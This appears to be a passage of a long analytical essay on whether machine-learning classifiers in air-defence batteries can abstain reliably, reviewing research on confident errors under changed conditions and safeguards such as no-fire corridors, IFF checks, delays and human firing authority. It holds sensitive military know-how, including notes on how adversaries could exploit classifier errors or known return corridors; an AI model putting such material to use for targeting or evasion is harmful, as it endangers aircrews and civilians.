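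The study reports the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a known type gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image of an unknown type. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A standard classifier using softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.80 with seven known types and four unknown ones. The AUC was also 0.80 when the wheeled types were known and the tracked types were unknown. But when the tracked types were known and the wheeled types were unknown, it was only 0.53, so confidence was almost useless for telling known vehicles from unknown ones. Adding a second network raised the three figures to 0.90, 0.87 and 0.79.

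With an AUC that close to 0.5, a threshold that rejects many of the unknown wheeled vehicles will usually reject almost as large a share of the known tracked ones. The study does not establish how many unknown vehicles scored above 95%, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The classifier was also fairly weak, with about 78% accuracy on the types it was trained on, and it used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

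A more accurate classifier might do better. Cuellar and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks that were good at telling known classes apart were also good at rejecting unknown ones. But Chen and colleagues found an exception among unknown objects that closely resemble a known class. They trained classifiers on photographs of 50 aircraft variants and tested them on 50 others. Using image features from DINOv2, a large pretrained network, a softmax threshold rejected nearly half of the photographs of known variants, yet it accepted 87% of the photographs of unknown variants on which the classifier was at least 90% confident. With features from an older and weaker network, it accepted 48% of such photographs.

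Those percentages exclude all the unknown aircraft that scored below 90%, so they do not show that the better network accepted more unknown aircraft overall. The weaker network was also of little use, since it correctly identified and accepted only 10% of the known photographs, compared with 50% for DINOv2. The two lines of research are compatible because better features can lower the scores of most unknown objects while leaving the closest lookalikes near the top. Those lookalikes are the most important ones for a hold-fire rule to catch.

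Radar results are sometimes more encouraging. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested recognition from range profiles, which record how strongly different parts of a target reflect along the radar's line of sight. Under simulated jamming, and with an added step for rejecting unknown targets, the system correctly identified 96% of known targets and separated them from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.91. The data, which covered 12 classes, were simulated, so the researchers chose the kinds of noise and jamming.

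Training on data from the place of use can also recover lost performance. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a study of vehicle detection in infrared drone images, adding real infrared images from two new settings to the training data raised a standard detection score by 16.7 and 26.7 points. An army may not have such images until it is already operating in the new setting.

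### How close this comes to a weapon

Learned classifiers dominate research on recognising targets in SAR images, as *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes. Companies also sell related software to armed forces. Teledyne FLIR OEM's Prism Ground ISR, for example, sorts objects, including military vehicles, into up to 15 classes, and customers can add more with synthetic training images (COTS Journal, *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches Prism Ground ISR Software for Tactical Perception*). This is surveillance software, so it is not evidence that any fielded weapon fires on the output of a learned classifier. The experiments above used research networks and publicly available or simulated data.

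Most of the radar and infrared experiments also used still images of ground vehicles, whereas an air defence system tracks moving objects and can use their speed, height and flight path. Those measurements could make it easier to tell a jet from a missile than one truck from another. But the softmax probabilities for a track must add up to 1, as they do for an image, and a flight path can be as misleading as a patch of ground if the training data contain too few combat landings. An adversary can also deliberately cause confident errors.

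Developers who have recordings of friendly aircraft on unusual approaches with their transponders off could leave those recordings out of training, then test the classifier on them. If the wrong labels mostly came with low confidence, a confidence threshold would stop most of them. The infrared results suggest that the outcome could depend heavily on which objects the developers leave out, so one reassuring test would not be enough.

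## How well abstention works when conditions change

An overconfident classifier can still support a useful hold-fire rule if its wrong answers get lower confidence scores than its right ones. But unfamiliar conditions can disrupt this ranking too. Rabanser and Papernot measured this effect, and other researchers have tried several ways to correct it. These methods reduce confident errors but do not reliably prevent them.

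### The gap from an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real classifier's ranking with a perfect one, in which every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy when it answers every case, and let $c$ be its coverage, the share of cases it answers. With the ideal ranking, its accuracy on those cases would be

$$A^*(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

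For example, if a classifier that is right 80% of the time answered only 90% of cases, its ideal accuracy on those cases would be 0.8/0.9, or 89%. If its real accuracy on them is 85%, the gap between ideal and real accuracy is about 4 percentage points.

Tests under two kinds of changed conditions showed that the gap widened as conditions moved further from those in training. CIFAR-10C takes small photographs and degrades them with 15 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17, part of a collection of tests called WILDS, tests whether a model can detect cancer in tissue samples, using images from a different hospital system than the training images. The hospital test is more worrying for a weapon, because nobody degraded its images on purpose.

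Measurements of this kind also overstate how well a hold-fire rule works. To measure accuracy at 80% coverage, a researcher finds the threshold that accepts 80% of the test cases, but a battery has to set its threshold in advance, using older data. If the new conditions raise confidence, that threshold will accept more cases than its designers planned, including more misclassified ones.

*VX-One* (2026) tested a fixed confidence threshold on classifiers trained to recognise network attacks, with one family of attacks left out of training at a time. In five of seven tests on one dataset, the classifiers' median confidence on the missing attacks was at least 99.9%. The threshold almost never made them abstain, and they labelled most of the missing attacks harmless. Classifiers whose probabilities were further from 1 abstained when they should have.

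### How much abstention still helps

Confidence usually remains somewhat useful when conditions change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. The models averaged 84% accuracy on clear pictures. Accuracy fell to 34% under the third of five levels of cloud and to 15% under the heaviest.

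The benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10% of pictures shrank to about zero as conditions got worse. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot avoid confident errors, but part of the decline would occur even if wrong answers always had the lowest confidence. In that ideal case, abstaining on 10% of pictures would raise accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the starting accuracy was 84%. When it was 15%, the gain would be less than 2 points, because most of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

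A fairer comparison uses the average gap over all coverage levels. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would be $a$ at every level, and the average gap would be $-a \ln a$.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Average gap, in points | Average gap if confidence were random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 84% | 3.8 | 15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 18.7 | 37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 20.1 | 28 |

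By this rough calculation, which uses averages over many models, ranking by confidence eliminated about three-quarters of the possible gap on clear pictures, half under moderate cloud and less than a third under the heaviest cloud. The ranking got much worse but remained better than chance. This helps a battery with a fixed threshold very little, because the models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, their calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points, and nearly all the models were overconfident.

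Testing on clear pictures would not have helped a buyer choose the safest model either, because the models' calibration ranking on clear pictures had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud.

### Why rescaling does not close the gap

One response to overconfidence is temperature scaling, which lowers all the scores by dividing them by a constant $T$. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, it improved calibration but did not close much of the gap.

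With two classes, it cannot change the gap at all. If the higher score exceeds the lower one by $\Delta$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Whatever the value of $T$, a case with a larger $\Delta$ gets a higher confidence, so the order stays the same.

With three or more classes, the order can occasionally change. Suppose one track gets scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another gets 0, −0.1 and −3. With $T = 1$, the first track has a confidence of 58% and the second 51%. With $T = 3$, their confidences are 41% and 43%, so the second ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot show that such swaps occur only with finely tuned patterns of scores, so they are too rare to close much of the gap.

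Rescaling may not even fix calibration once conditions change, because developers choose $T$ using data from the old conditions. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison covering 80 combinations of distortion type and intensity, found that temperature scaling worked well on slightly distorted images but that calibration deteriorated sharply as the distortion grew. The newer satellite models have the same problem. For those pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average calibration error under moderate cloud was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after.

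### Ensembles

An ensemble can change how cases rank by confidence. To build one, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then average their probabilities. Suppose three networks give a friendly jet a 99%, 60% and 55% probability of being a missile. The average is 71%, so a battery with a 95% threshold holds fire, although it would have fired using the first network alone.

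This works only if the networks make different mistakes, which they may not do if they all learned from data with the same gap.

In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on familiar photographs, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap more than any other method. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small extra network to predict when a classifier would be wrong. On the harder sets of photographs, this network found many mistakes that a single classifier's confidence had missed, but it could add little to what an ensemble's confidence already revealed.

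Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of networks were the most accurate method on distorted images and the best calibrated when distortion was severe. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, so the added cost is modest for a system as expensive as an air defence. They also found that high-confidence predictions were more accurate from ensembles than from single networks, which is what a hold-fire rule needs.

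The gains in the satellite study were smaller and less consistent. For one model, Prithvi, an ensemble reduced the calibration error by 2.6 points under moderate cloud but increased it by 2.7 points under the heaviest cloud. This was a weaker test of the idea because Lehmann and colleagues varied only the final layer of each model. The networks in each ensemble were otherwise identical, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

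The same study tested replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases its predictions on many possible functions instead of one. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the calibration error on clear pictures, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. The Gaussian process was also difficult to train.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data. A typical detector measures the distance between the features that a network computes for a new object and those of the training examples. If the distance is too great, the system abstains, however confident the classifier is.

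In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would let through the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. For example, it could let through a jet misclassified as a missile because the jet's path resembles those of recorded missiles. The detector could also reject unfamiliar objects that the classifier had labelled correctly. An air defence system might then hold fire on a real missile because an enemy had repainted or slightly modified it, or because rain had altered its radar echo.

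Heng and Soh compared several such detectors with ordinary softmax confidence. Their test sets mixed familiar and changed data, and they scored each method on a scale where 0 is an ideal ranking and 1 is no better than random. On photographs with blur, fog and similar effects, one popular detector scored 1.59 with the image model CLIP, which is worse than random, while softmax confidence scored 0.33.

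Combining distance with confidence does not necessarily help either, and can make a system worse at finding its own mistakes. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this on familiar photographs. Softmax confidence ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 92% of the time, but a combination of confidence, distance and a related measure did so only 88% of the time. The study used one small network and a simple measure of distance, and it did not test changed conditions.

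### Scores built for changed conditions

Liang and colleagues proposed using the scores that a network produces before softmax. Their simplest measure is the margin, the difference between the two highest scores. If a track scores 6 as an anti-radiation missile, 2 as a cruise missile and 0 as a ballistic missile, its margin is 4. Doubling every network score doubles every margin, so the ranking of cases by margin stays the same. A second version also adjusts for the size of each class's weights, so it measures the object's distance from the boundary where its label would change.

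The reasoning is that a moderate change in conditions will mostly push objects across nearby boundaries, so the mistakes will have small margins and the system can reject them. In a simulation with four overlapping groups of points, the margin did better than softmax confidence when the researchers moved the points slightly, but lost its advantage at high coverage when they moved the points a long way. Liang and colleagues consider the second result less important, since nobody would deploy a classifier that performed so badly. But an army might deploy one that had performed well in testing and discover the change only in combat.

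Another test used an accurate network on a mixture of familiar photographs and photographs of objects outside its 1,000 categories. With softmax confidence and most other scores, the error rate did not keep falling as the threshold rose. At the strictest thresholds, it jumped almost to its level without abstention. This did not happen with the margins or with a detector based on the nearest training examples.

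*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a condition under which a stricter threshold cannot increase the error rate: cases with higher confidence must be wrong no more often than cases with lower confidence. In the photograph test, softmax confidence did not meet this condition at the top of the scale, where a cautious commander would set the threshold. Requiring near-certainty before firing therefore may not make a weapon safe.

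Margins also have limits. With only two classes, they rank cases in the same order as softmax confidence. They can also grow as an object moves away from the training data. In the earlier example with a single measurement of descent, the margin was 3 at the edge of the training data and 9 far beyond it, so a margin rule would have allowed fire more readily at the less familiar object.

Heng and Soh's likelihood-ratio rule uses the classifier's past mistakes to decide when to abstain. One version compares a new case with the most similar training examples the classifier got right and the most similar ones it got wrong. The system answers if the case is much closer to the examples the classifier got right. Heng and Soh got their best results by adding this comparison to the margin.

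| Score (0 is ideal, 1 is random) | CLIP, photographs | EVA, photographs | Text reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Likelihood ratio and margin | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

The combined score gives a large improvement on photographs. For CLIP, it eliminated more than half of the shortfall that softmax confidence left. But it made almost no difference on text reviews from new users, so a developer could not assume that it would work on radar tracks.

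The method does not need many labelled examples. With a tenth of the ImageNet training labels, the combined score was nearly as good as with all of them. But if none of the stored mistakes involves a jet with a dead transponder, such a jet may most closely resemble the missiles that the classifier labelled correctly.

This research also leaves open how to choose the threshold in practice. Liang and colleagues say they measured only the potential of their scores and left that choice to future work. A better ranking makes a good threshold possible, but someone still has to find it without labelled data from the battlefield.

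### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Developers measure how well the true label fits each of a set of labelled examples that they did not use in training. They choose a cut-off that would include the true label in, say, 90% of those examples. For a new object, the system lists every label that meets the cut-off. A battery might fire only when the list contains "missile" and nothing else.

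If the new cases come from the same conditions as the labelled ones, the set will include the true label about 90% of the time. This holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. But the 90% is an average over all cases, including those whose sets contain several labels. Out of 1,000 tracks, about 100 would have sets that leave out the true label, and many of those sets could contain only "missile" without violating the guarantee.

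The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested it on Camelyon17, where it held for images similar to the training data but failed for images from elsewhere. It also failed when only the proportions of the classes changed, as they would if a battery moved from a test range to a busy airfield.

Even a small change in the data can make prediction sets miss the right label more often than intended. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer collections of photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), sets designed to contain the right label 80% of the time did so only 66% and 64% of the time on these collections. The study's own method raised the figures to 92% and 88% without using new labels, but its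 sets contained more than two labels on average. Ordinary conformal prediction met the 80% target with about 1.4 labels per set when it used labelled examples from the new collections.

A battery that fires only on single-label sets would therefore fire much less often under the repaired method. That may be the right response to an unfamiliar situation, but it also makes the battery less useful against a real attack.

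Failures can be far more severe than these. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of prediction tasks affected by COVID-19, prediction sets designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so between 84% and 99.9% of the time in validation. On later data, the range was 12% to 100%. Two standard statistical tests detected a change in the data in every task, but could not distinguish the disastrous cases from the harmless ones. From such a test, a commander would learn that conditions were new, which is often obvious in a war, but not whether the classifier was still reliable.

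### Language models

There is less evidence on whether language models abstain when conditions change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) asked Google's Gemini questions about videos and then removed two-thirds of the frames. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly, so it did not properly reflect the missing evidence. Stricter confidence thresholds still reduced errors, so its confidence was useful for comparing answers. Google has released newer models, and the study did not involve weapons. A system that summarised the air picture for a crew would need to do better than Gemini did, because its confidence should drop when a data link fails.

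### What theory rules out

Some of the failures above are unavoidable, though others may be due to imperfect methods. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why no classifier can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary new conditions. First, some inputs are so far from the training data that the data do not determine their labels. Second, a classifier that makes even one mistake can have a high error rate if most new cases resemble the input it got wrong.

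An adversary can deliberately make a rare error common by finding one mistake and repeating the conditions that cause it. Ordinary flight operations could have the same effect. For example, a classifier might mislabel jets on an approach that made up 1 in 100,000 of its test cases, and a new airfield might then put every returning jet on that approach.

Abstaining helps only if the system makes few errors without abstaining on the familiar cases that the classifier handles well. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is impossible with labelled training data alone, even for very simple classifiers, but possible if the system also has unlabelled examples from the new conditions.

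The Rejectron algorithm starts with a classifier trained in the usual way, then searches for an alternative that matches it on the training data but differs from it on many of the new examples. When it finds one, it abstains wherever the two differ, and it keeps searching until no such alternative remains.

Suppose the original classifier has learned that steep descents mean missiles. An alternative classifier might treat steep descents towards an airfield as landing jets. If the training data contain no combat landings, both fit the data equally well. Once the battery has recorded many steep descents towards the airfield, the two classifiers disagree on enough tracks for the algorithm to detect it, and the system abstains on tracks like these. This does not require identifying what any of the recorded tracks really were.

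A single unusual jet would not have this effect. The algorithm has to ignore disagreements that affect only a few new examples, because there is usually some alternative classifier that would label almost any given case differently. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that abstaining wherever the training data do not determine the label can mean abstaining on everything, even when conditions have not changed.

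They improved on the earlier result by giving abstention a cost. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs $\alpha$. Their method chooses when to abstain by considering every classifier in a given family that fits the training data, and minimising the loss if the worst of them turned out to be true. With $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled new ones, the expected loss per case is at most

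$$\alpha\,|P-Q| + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

Here $|P-Q|$ measures how much the old and new conditions differ, from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common, and $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The first term comes from abstaining on what is new and the second, as usual, from learning from limited data.

For a very simple family with $d = 10$, the second term is about 0.03 with 10,000 examples of each kind. With 100 examples of each, it exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. Modern neural networks are much more flexible and would need correspondingly more data for the bound to be useful.

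Later research has produced faster algorithms and variations on the idea. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies the same setting, including cases where no classifier in the family is perfect. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a system that can reject the whole set of new data instead of individual cases. A battery using this approach would switch off automatic classification until someone had collected better training data.

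### What the guarantees would require in combat

To use these results, a battery would need recordings from the conditions it would fight in. Friendly flights would quickly supply many, but enemy missiles would supply few, as the nine engagements of 2003 suggest. Recordings from the quiet weeks before a war would also lack wartime interference, damaged aircraft and whatever the enemy was holding in reserve. The battery would also need working data recorders, which the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 reportedly didn't have.

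The theorems also assume that the measurements determine what an object is, and that this relationship stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, where the law depends only on the image itself. Radar tracks fit the assumption less well, because an anti-radiation missile and a jet with a dead transponder could produce the same measurements for several seconds. No rule based on those measurements could then label both correctly. If even the best available classifier is wrong 1% of the time, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the guaranteed rate of errors and abstentions cannot fall below the order of the square root of 1%, which is 10%.

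Even a low guaranteed loss might not protect friendly pilots. Over the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003, a 1% error rate would allow 410 errors. To reduce the second term of Kalai and Kanade's bound to 1 in 10,000 for the same very simple family, a developer would need about 4.8 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. The 2003 campaign may have produced millions of observations of friendly aircraft, but there might not have been enough data until the war was over.

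The first term is also a problem. It is small when abstaining does little harm, as when a website sends a doubtful image to a moderator, but with the losses assumed earlier for an anti-radiation missile, holding fire on a real missile carries a loss of 10/19, more than half the loss for killing a friend.

The most practical use may be between engagements. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running their method once a day on a content filter's recent decisions and having people inspect the suspicious ones. An air force could do the same with each day's tracks, looking for groups that its classifier had labelled as missiles on weak grounds. If analysts found a cluster near a friendly return route, commanders could restrict fire there before the next night's missions.

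## Safeguards that do not depend on the system's own uncertainty

Commanders can restrict fire without knowing how certain a system is. If they forbid a battery from firing into a strip of sky reserved for returning jets, the order protects those jets whether the software is 60% or 99.99% sure they are missiles.

An independent safeguard can stop an engagement even when the classifier's confidence is high, and it does not fail for the same reason as the classifier. A confidence threshold does not qualify, because a high-confidence error passes it. A second identification friend or foe (IFF) query to a dead transponder does not qualify either, because it gets no reply, just like the first.

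Shared causes limit what a safeguard can achieve. Let $w$ be the chance that a battery confidently mislabels a friendly aircraft, $\beta$ the share of those errors whose cause also disables the safeguard, and $q$ the chance that the safeguard fails in the remaining cases. Then

$$P(\text{friend engaged}) = w\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,q]$$

Suppose that $w$ is 1 in 10,000 and $q$ is 5%. With no shared causes, the battery engages one friendly aircraft in 200,000. If $\beta$ is 30%, it engages about one in 30,000. Reducing $q$ to zero would then improve the figure only to one in 33,000, so engineers would do better to look for the shared causes.

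The table gives a rough judgment of which safeguards might have prevented the three friendly-fire shootdowns with the best public evidence.

| Safeguard | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fire corridor | Probably | Only if the track was a real jet | Perhaps |
| Transponder check and cockpit warning | Probably | No evidence that it would | No, the known faults were on the ship |
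| Different sensor or shared picture | Probably | Probably | Only if the links had worked |
| Narrower threat categories | Probably | Only if the track was a real jet | No |
| Required delay | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Limits on automatic mode | No | Perhaps | No |
| Authority held by another command | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |

### Corridors and no-fire zones

A return corridor is a strip of airspace that friendly aircraft use to fly home at set heights and times. Planners can route it away from missile batteries or forbid the batteries from firing into it. The Tornado had a published return procedure but neither kind of protection. According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF board recommended closer coordination between the organisations that plan and run air operations.

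A no-fire order has to depend on where an object is, not on its label. If the order exempted anything labelled as a missile, the battery could still have fired at the Tornado. Exempting only very fast objects would be safer. With a minimum speed of 600 metres per second, for example, the battery could still engage many ballistic missiles, while a jet coming in to land would be far too slow to qualify. But a phantom track can have a false speed, and one that appears outside the corridor can draw an interceptor towards a jet inside the corridor.

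Forbidding fire in a corridor can let more attackers through if the enemy knows the route. Suppose that 2% of slow attackers would pass through the corridor by chance. If the enemy learns the route and sends half its attackers along it, half get through instead of 2%. Corridors also lead to airfields and aircraft carriers, which the enemy particularly wants to hit. Planners can move the corridor often, but they have to tell every battery and aircrew about each change.

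Such plans can fail to reach the crews who fire the missiles. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the carrier air wing's air-defence briefing, and some of the units involved never received it. A corridor would have done little to protect the Super Hornets if the cruiser's crew had not known where it was.

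Poor coordination is also a common cause of fratricide on the ground. According to Army figures given by the Office of Technology Assessment, coordination problems caused 45% of 58 direct-fire fratricide incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, while misidentified targets caused 26%. The shares may differ for air defence, but they suggest that telling shooters where friendly forces are can matter more than helping them recognise a target.

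### Finding IFF faults before an engagement

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after take-off, in which a missing reply would count as a fault instead of going unnoticed. The recommended cockpit warning would cover faults that developed later in the flight. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said that work on the recommendations was under way.

Neither measure can stop a launch by itself. Each gives the aircrew a chance to learn about a fault that would otherwise mislead both the battery's software and its crew, and so reduces both $w$ and $\beta$. These are the easiest precautions to justify because they don't restrict what a battery may shoot at, so they lead to almost no missed attackers. They can still fail if the aircrew gets a warning but has poor instructions for flying without IFF, as the Tornado's crew did.

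A stronger measure is to build IFF into the launch controls. A commentator in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* writes that Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries the target in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, before any shot, and blocks the launch if the target gives a valid reply. This account has no official confirmation. Such a lock could stop a crew from firing even if it was certain the target was a missile, but only if the reply reached the ship. If Gettysburg had a working lock that night, the two launches suggest that no valid reply reached the ship.

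Crews therefore need to check their own ship's equipment. They could query a friendly aircraft in a known position at the start of each watch, and tell everyone on watch if no reply appeared.

In December 2025, a senior Navy officer told reporters that the service had invested over $55 million since the shootdown to correct problems in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. TWZ reports that another officer said the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the board. A second ship with the same fault might have confirmed Gettysburg's mistake, so checking other ships was worthwhile. The Navy also introduced 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation for surface ships. Without failure rates from before and after these changes, outsiders can't tell how much they have reduced the risk.

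IFF also has to work between allies. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that identification technology too secret to share would be of limited use in a coalition. In 2003 the American battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked even the coalition's unencrypted codes.

### A second sensor and a shared air picture

A second sensor helps most when it measures something different from the first. Near Karbala, the same interference could affect two Patriot radars. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, so they should have shown no launch matching the false missile track. A radar aircraft might also have shown a friendly jet nearby.

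A battery can let a second sensor veto shots or require it to confirm each threat. If the sensor only has a veto, the battery can still fire when the link between them fails, but friendly aircraft lose that protection. Requiring confirmation keeps friendly aircraft safe during a failure because the battery can't fire at all. If the link worked 90% of the time, a battery that required confirmation would lose about 10% of its shots at real attackers, and more if the enemy jammed the link during attacks.

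Gettysburg had much of the equipment for a shared picture, but several seemingly independent sources of evidence were weak on the same night. Sharing can also spread a mistake, as it did within the strike group.

The Defense Science Board hoped that MEADS, a planned successor to Patriot, would improve matters. Each MEADS battery would have three radars covering every direction and good connections to other air defences, and Patriot units were due to finish switching to it around 2015. The Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS. Equipment may not have been the only obstacle, since one briefing to the board concerned a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and limits on matching tracks in the department's own regulations.

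### Narrower threat categories

Stricter criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. But they change only the classifier, so they make wrong labels rarer and do not stop the shot when a label is wrong.

Whether such criteria are worthwhile depends on the enemy's weapons. With the losses assumed earlier, 19 for each friendly aircraft shot down and 10 for each missed anti-radiation missile, criteria that save two friendly aircraft are worth having unless they let through four or more missiles.

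Recognising an aircraft's type may not show which side it belongs to. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1993 that enemies and allies might own the same equipment. A jet that the software correctly recognises as an American-made fighter could be friendly or hostile.

### A required delay

A rule could require every battery to wait until the last moment at which an interceptor could still stop the object in time.

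Suppose an interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and has to hit its target at least 8 kilometres from the battery. The interceptor takes 8 seconds to fly that far. A missile approaching at 700 metres per second covers 5.6 kilometres in that time, so the battery has to launch by the time the missile is 13.6 kilometres away. If the system labels the target a missile at 50 kilometres, the crew can wait 52 seconds before launching. For a jet mislabelled as a missile at the same distance but approaching at 250 metres per second, the crew could wait 160 seconds, until the jet was 10 kilometres away.

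The rule therefore gives more time to slower objects, which are more likely to be aircraft. It does so even if nobody doubts the label. But it relies on an accurate speed, so a phantom track could defeat it.

Waiting until the last moment leaves the battery no time for a second shot. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, losing that shot raises the share of attackers that get through from 4% to 20%.

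For a delay to help, new evidence must also arrive before it ends. The Tornado's flight path was about to change, after which the system would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks at about the time of the launches, so a delay of two or three minutes might have saved the jet. But the ship may not have had that long, because a cruise missile that first appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 280 metres per second arrives in 107 seconds.

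### Limits on automatic mode

Keeping launchers on standby was a crude limit on automatic mode, and it failed near Karbala when an order to make the launchers ready caused the system to fire. Semi-automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18, although operators in three places already believed they were tracking a missile. It would not have helped the Tornado or the Super Hornet, because people decided to fire at both.

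Requiring approval for every shot can leave many missiles unengaged in a large attack. If 20 missiles arrive within 90 seconds and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only nine. A less restrictive limit would allow automatic fire only after a launch warning, only towards the threatened sector and only for ten minutes at a time. Automatic fire would then switch off even if everyone forgot about it, but an attack could last longer than ten minutes.

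Batteries could also confine automatic mode to ballistic missiles, but this is less useful when aircraft and missiles attack together. The Defense Science Board predicted in 2005 that Patriot would face such attacks, and still recommended more human oversight of the system's major actions. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were all attacking when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

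### Authority held by another command

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. If that rule had applied from the start of the war, it would probably have saved the Tornado, because the battery would have had to hold fire while waiting for a reply. It might have saved the F/A-18 too, since the Air Force could have checked for friendly flights in the area. But in Hawley's view, the rule removed Patriot from the defence against ballistic missiles. If permission had arrived in time for one missile in three, Patriot would have engaged only three of the nine it faced in the war.

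The order did no harm, because no more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, but commanders could not have known that none would come when they gave it. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

A less drastic arrangement would let batteries fire on their own authority when a satellite had confirmed a launch. It would also need a technical lock to enforce it, because Iranian procedures reportedly required operators to get permission before firing, and the operator who shot down Flight 752 fired without it.

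A battery that needs permission to fire must hold fire if it hears nothing. On Gettysburg, superiors could intervene, but the captain was free to shoot if they said nothing. An expert quoted by Task & Purpose explains that superior officers must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous, but they can do so only if they notice the mistake in time.

Senior officers can also misjudge the overall risk long before an engagement. Air Force Times reports that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had not properly assessed the strike group's combined problems with equipment and proficiency. A better assessment could have led to tighter limits on fire before that night.

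### The dispute over human control and speed

Supporters of faster automation can point to the attack on Kuwait. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) describes a report that one Kuwaiti jet fired all three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. One of the drones hit a base and killed six Americans. A slower defence might have spared the F-15Es but let more drones through.

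Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the argument about speed in an interview with Pirate Wires, using a more extreme example, the planned Golden Dome missile shield. Its interceptors in space would have about 90 seconds after a missile's launch to hit it, before it releases decoys and multiple warheads. Michael argued that people cannot find, target and shoot at a missile from orbit in that time, so the system needs automation. AI might also help it tell a warhead from a decoy.

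Anthropic, an AI company, opposed the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons during a contract dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, its chief executive accepts that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but objects that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His objection concerns general-purpose AI models and gives little evidence about whether a specialised radar classifier is reliable enough for a particular task.

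Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on more than was apparent from their public argument. By Michael's account in SecurityWeek, Anthropic offered exceptions for a hypersonic missile attack and a drone swarm. Michael rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted those terms. Part of the dispute was therefore about who should decide when automation is acceptable.

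Speed is a strong argument for automation when there is no time to consult a person and few friendly aircraft are at risk. Both may be true when an interceptor is aimed at a missile climbing from enemy territory. But a Patriot battery beside a busy friendly airfield puts many friendly aircraft at risk, even when time is short. Human control is most useful there, provided the operator has other evidence and enough time to use it.

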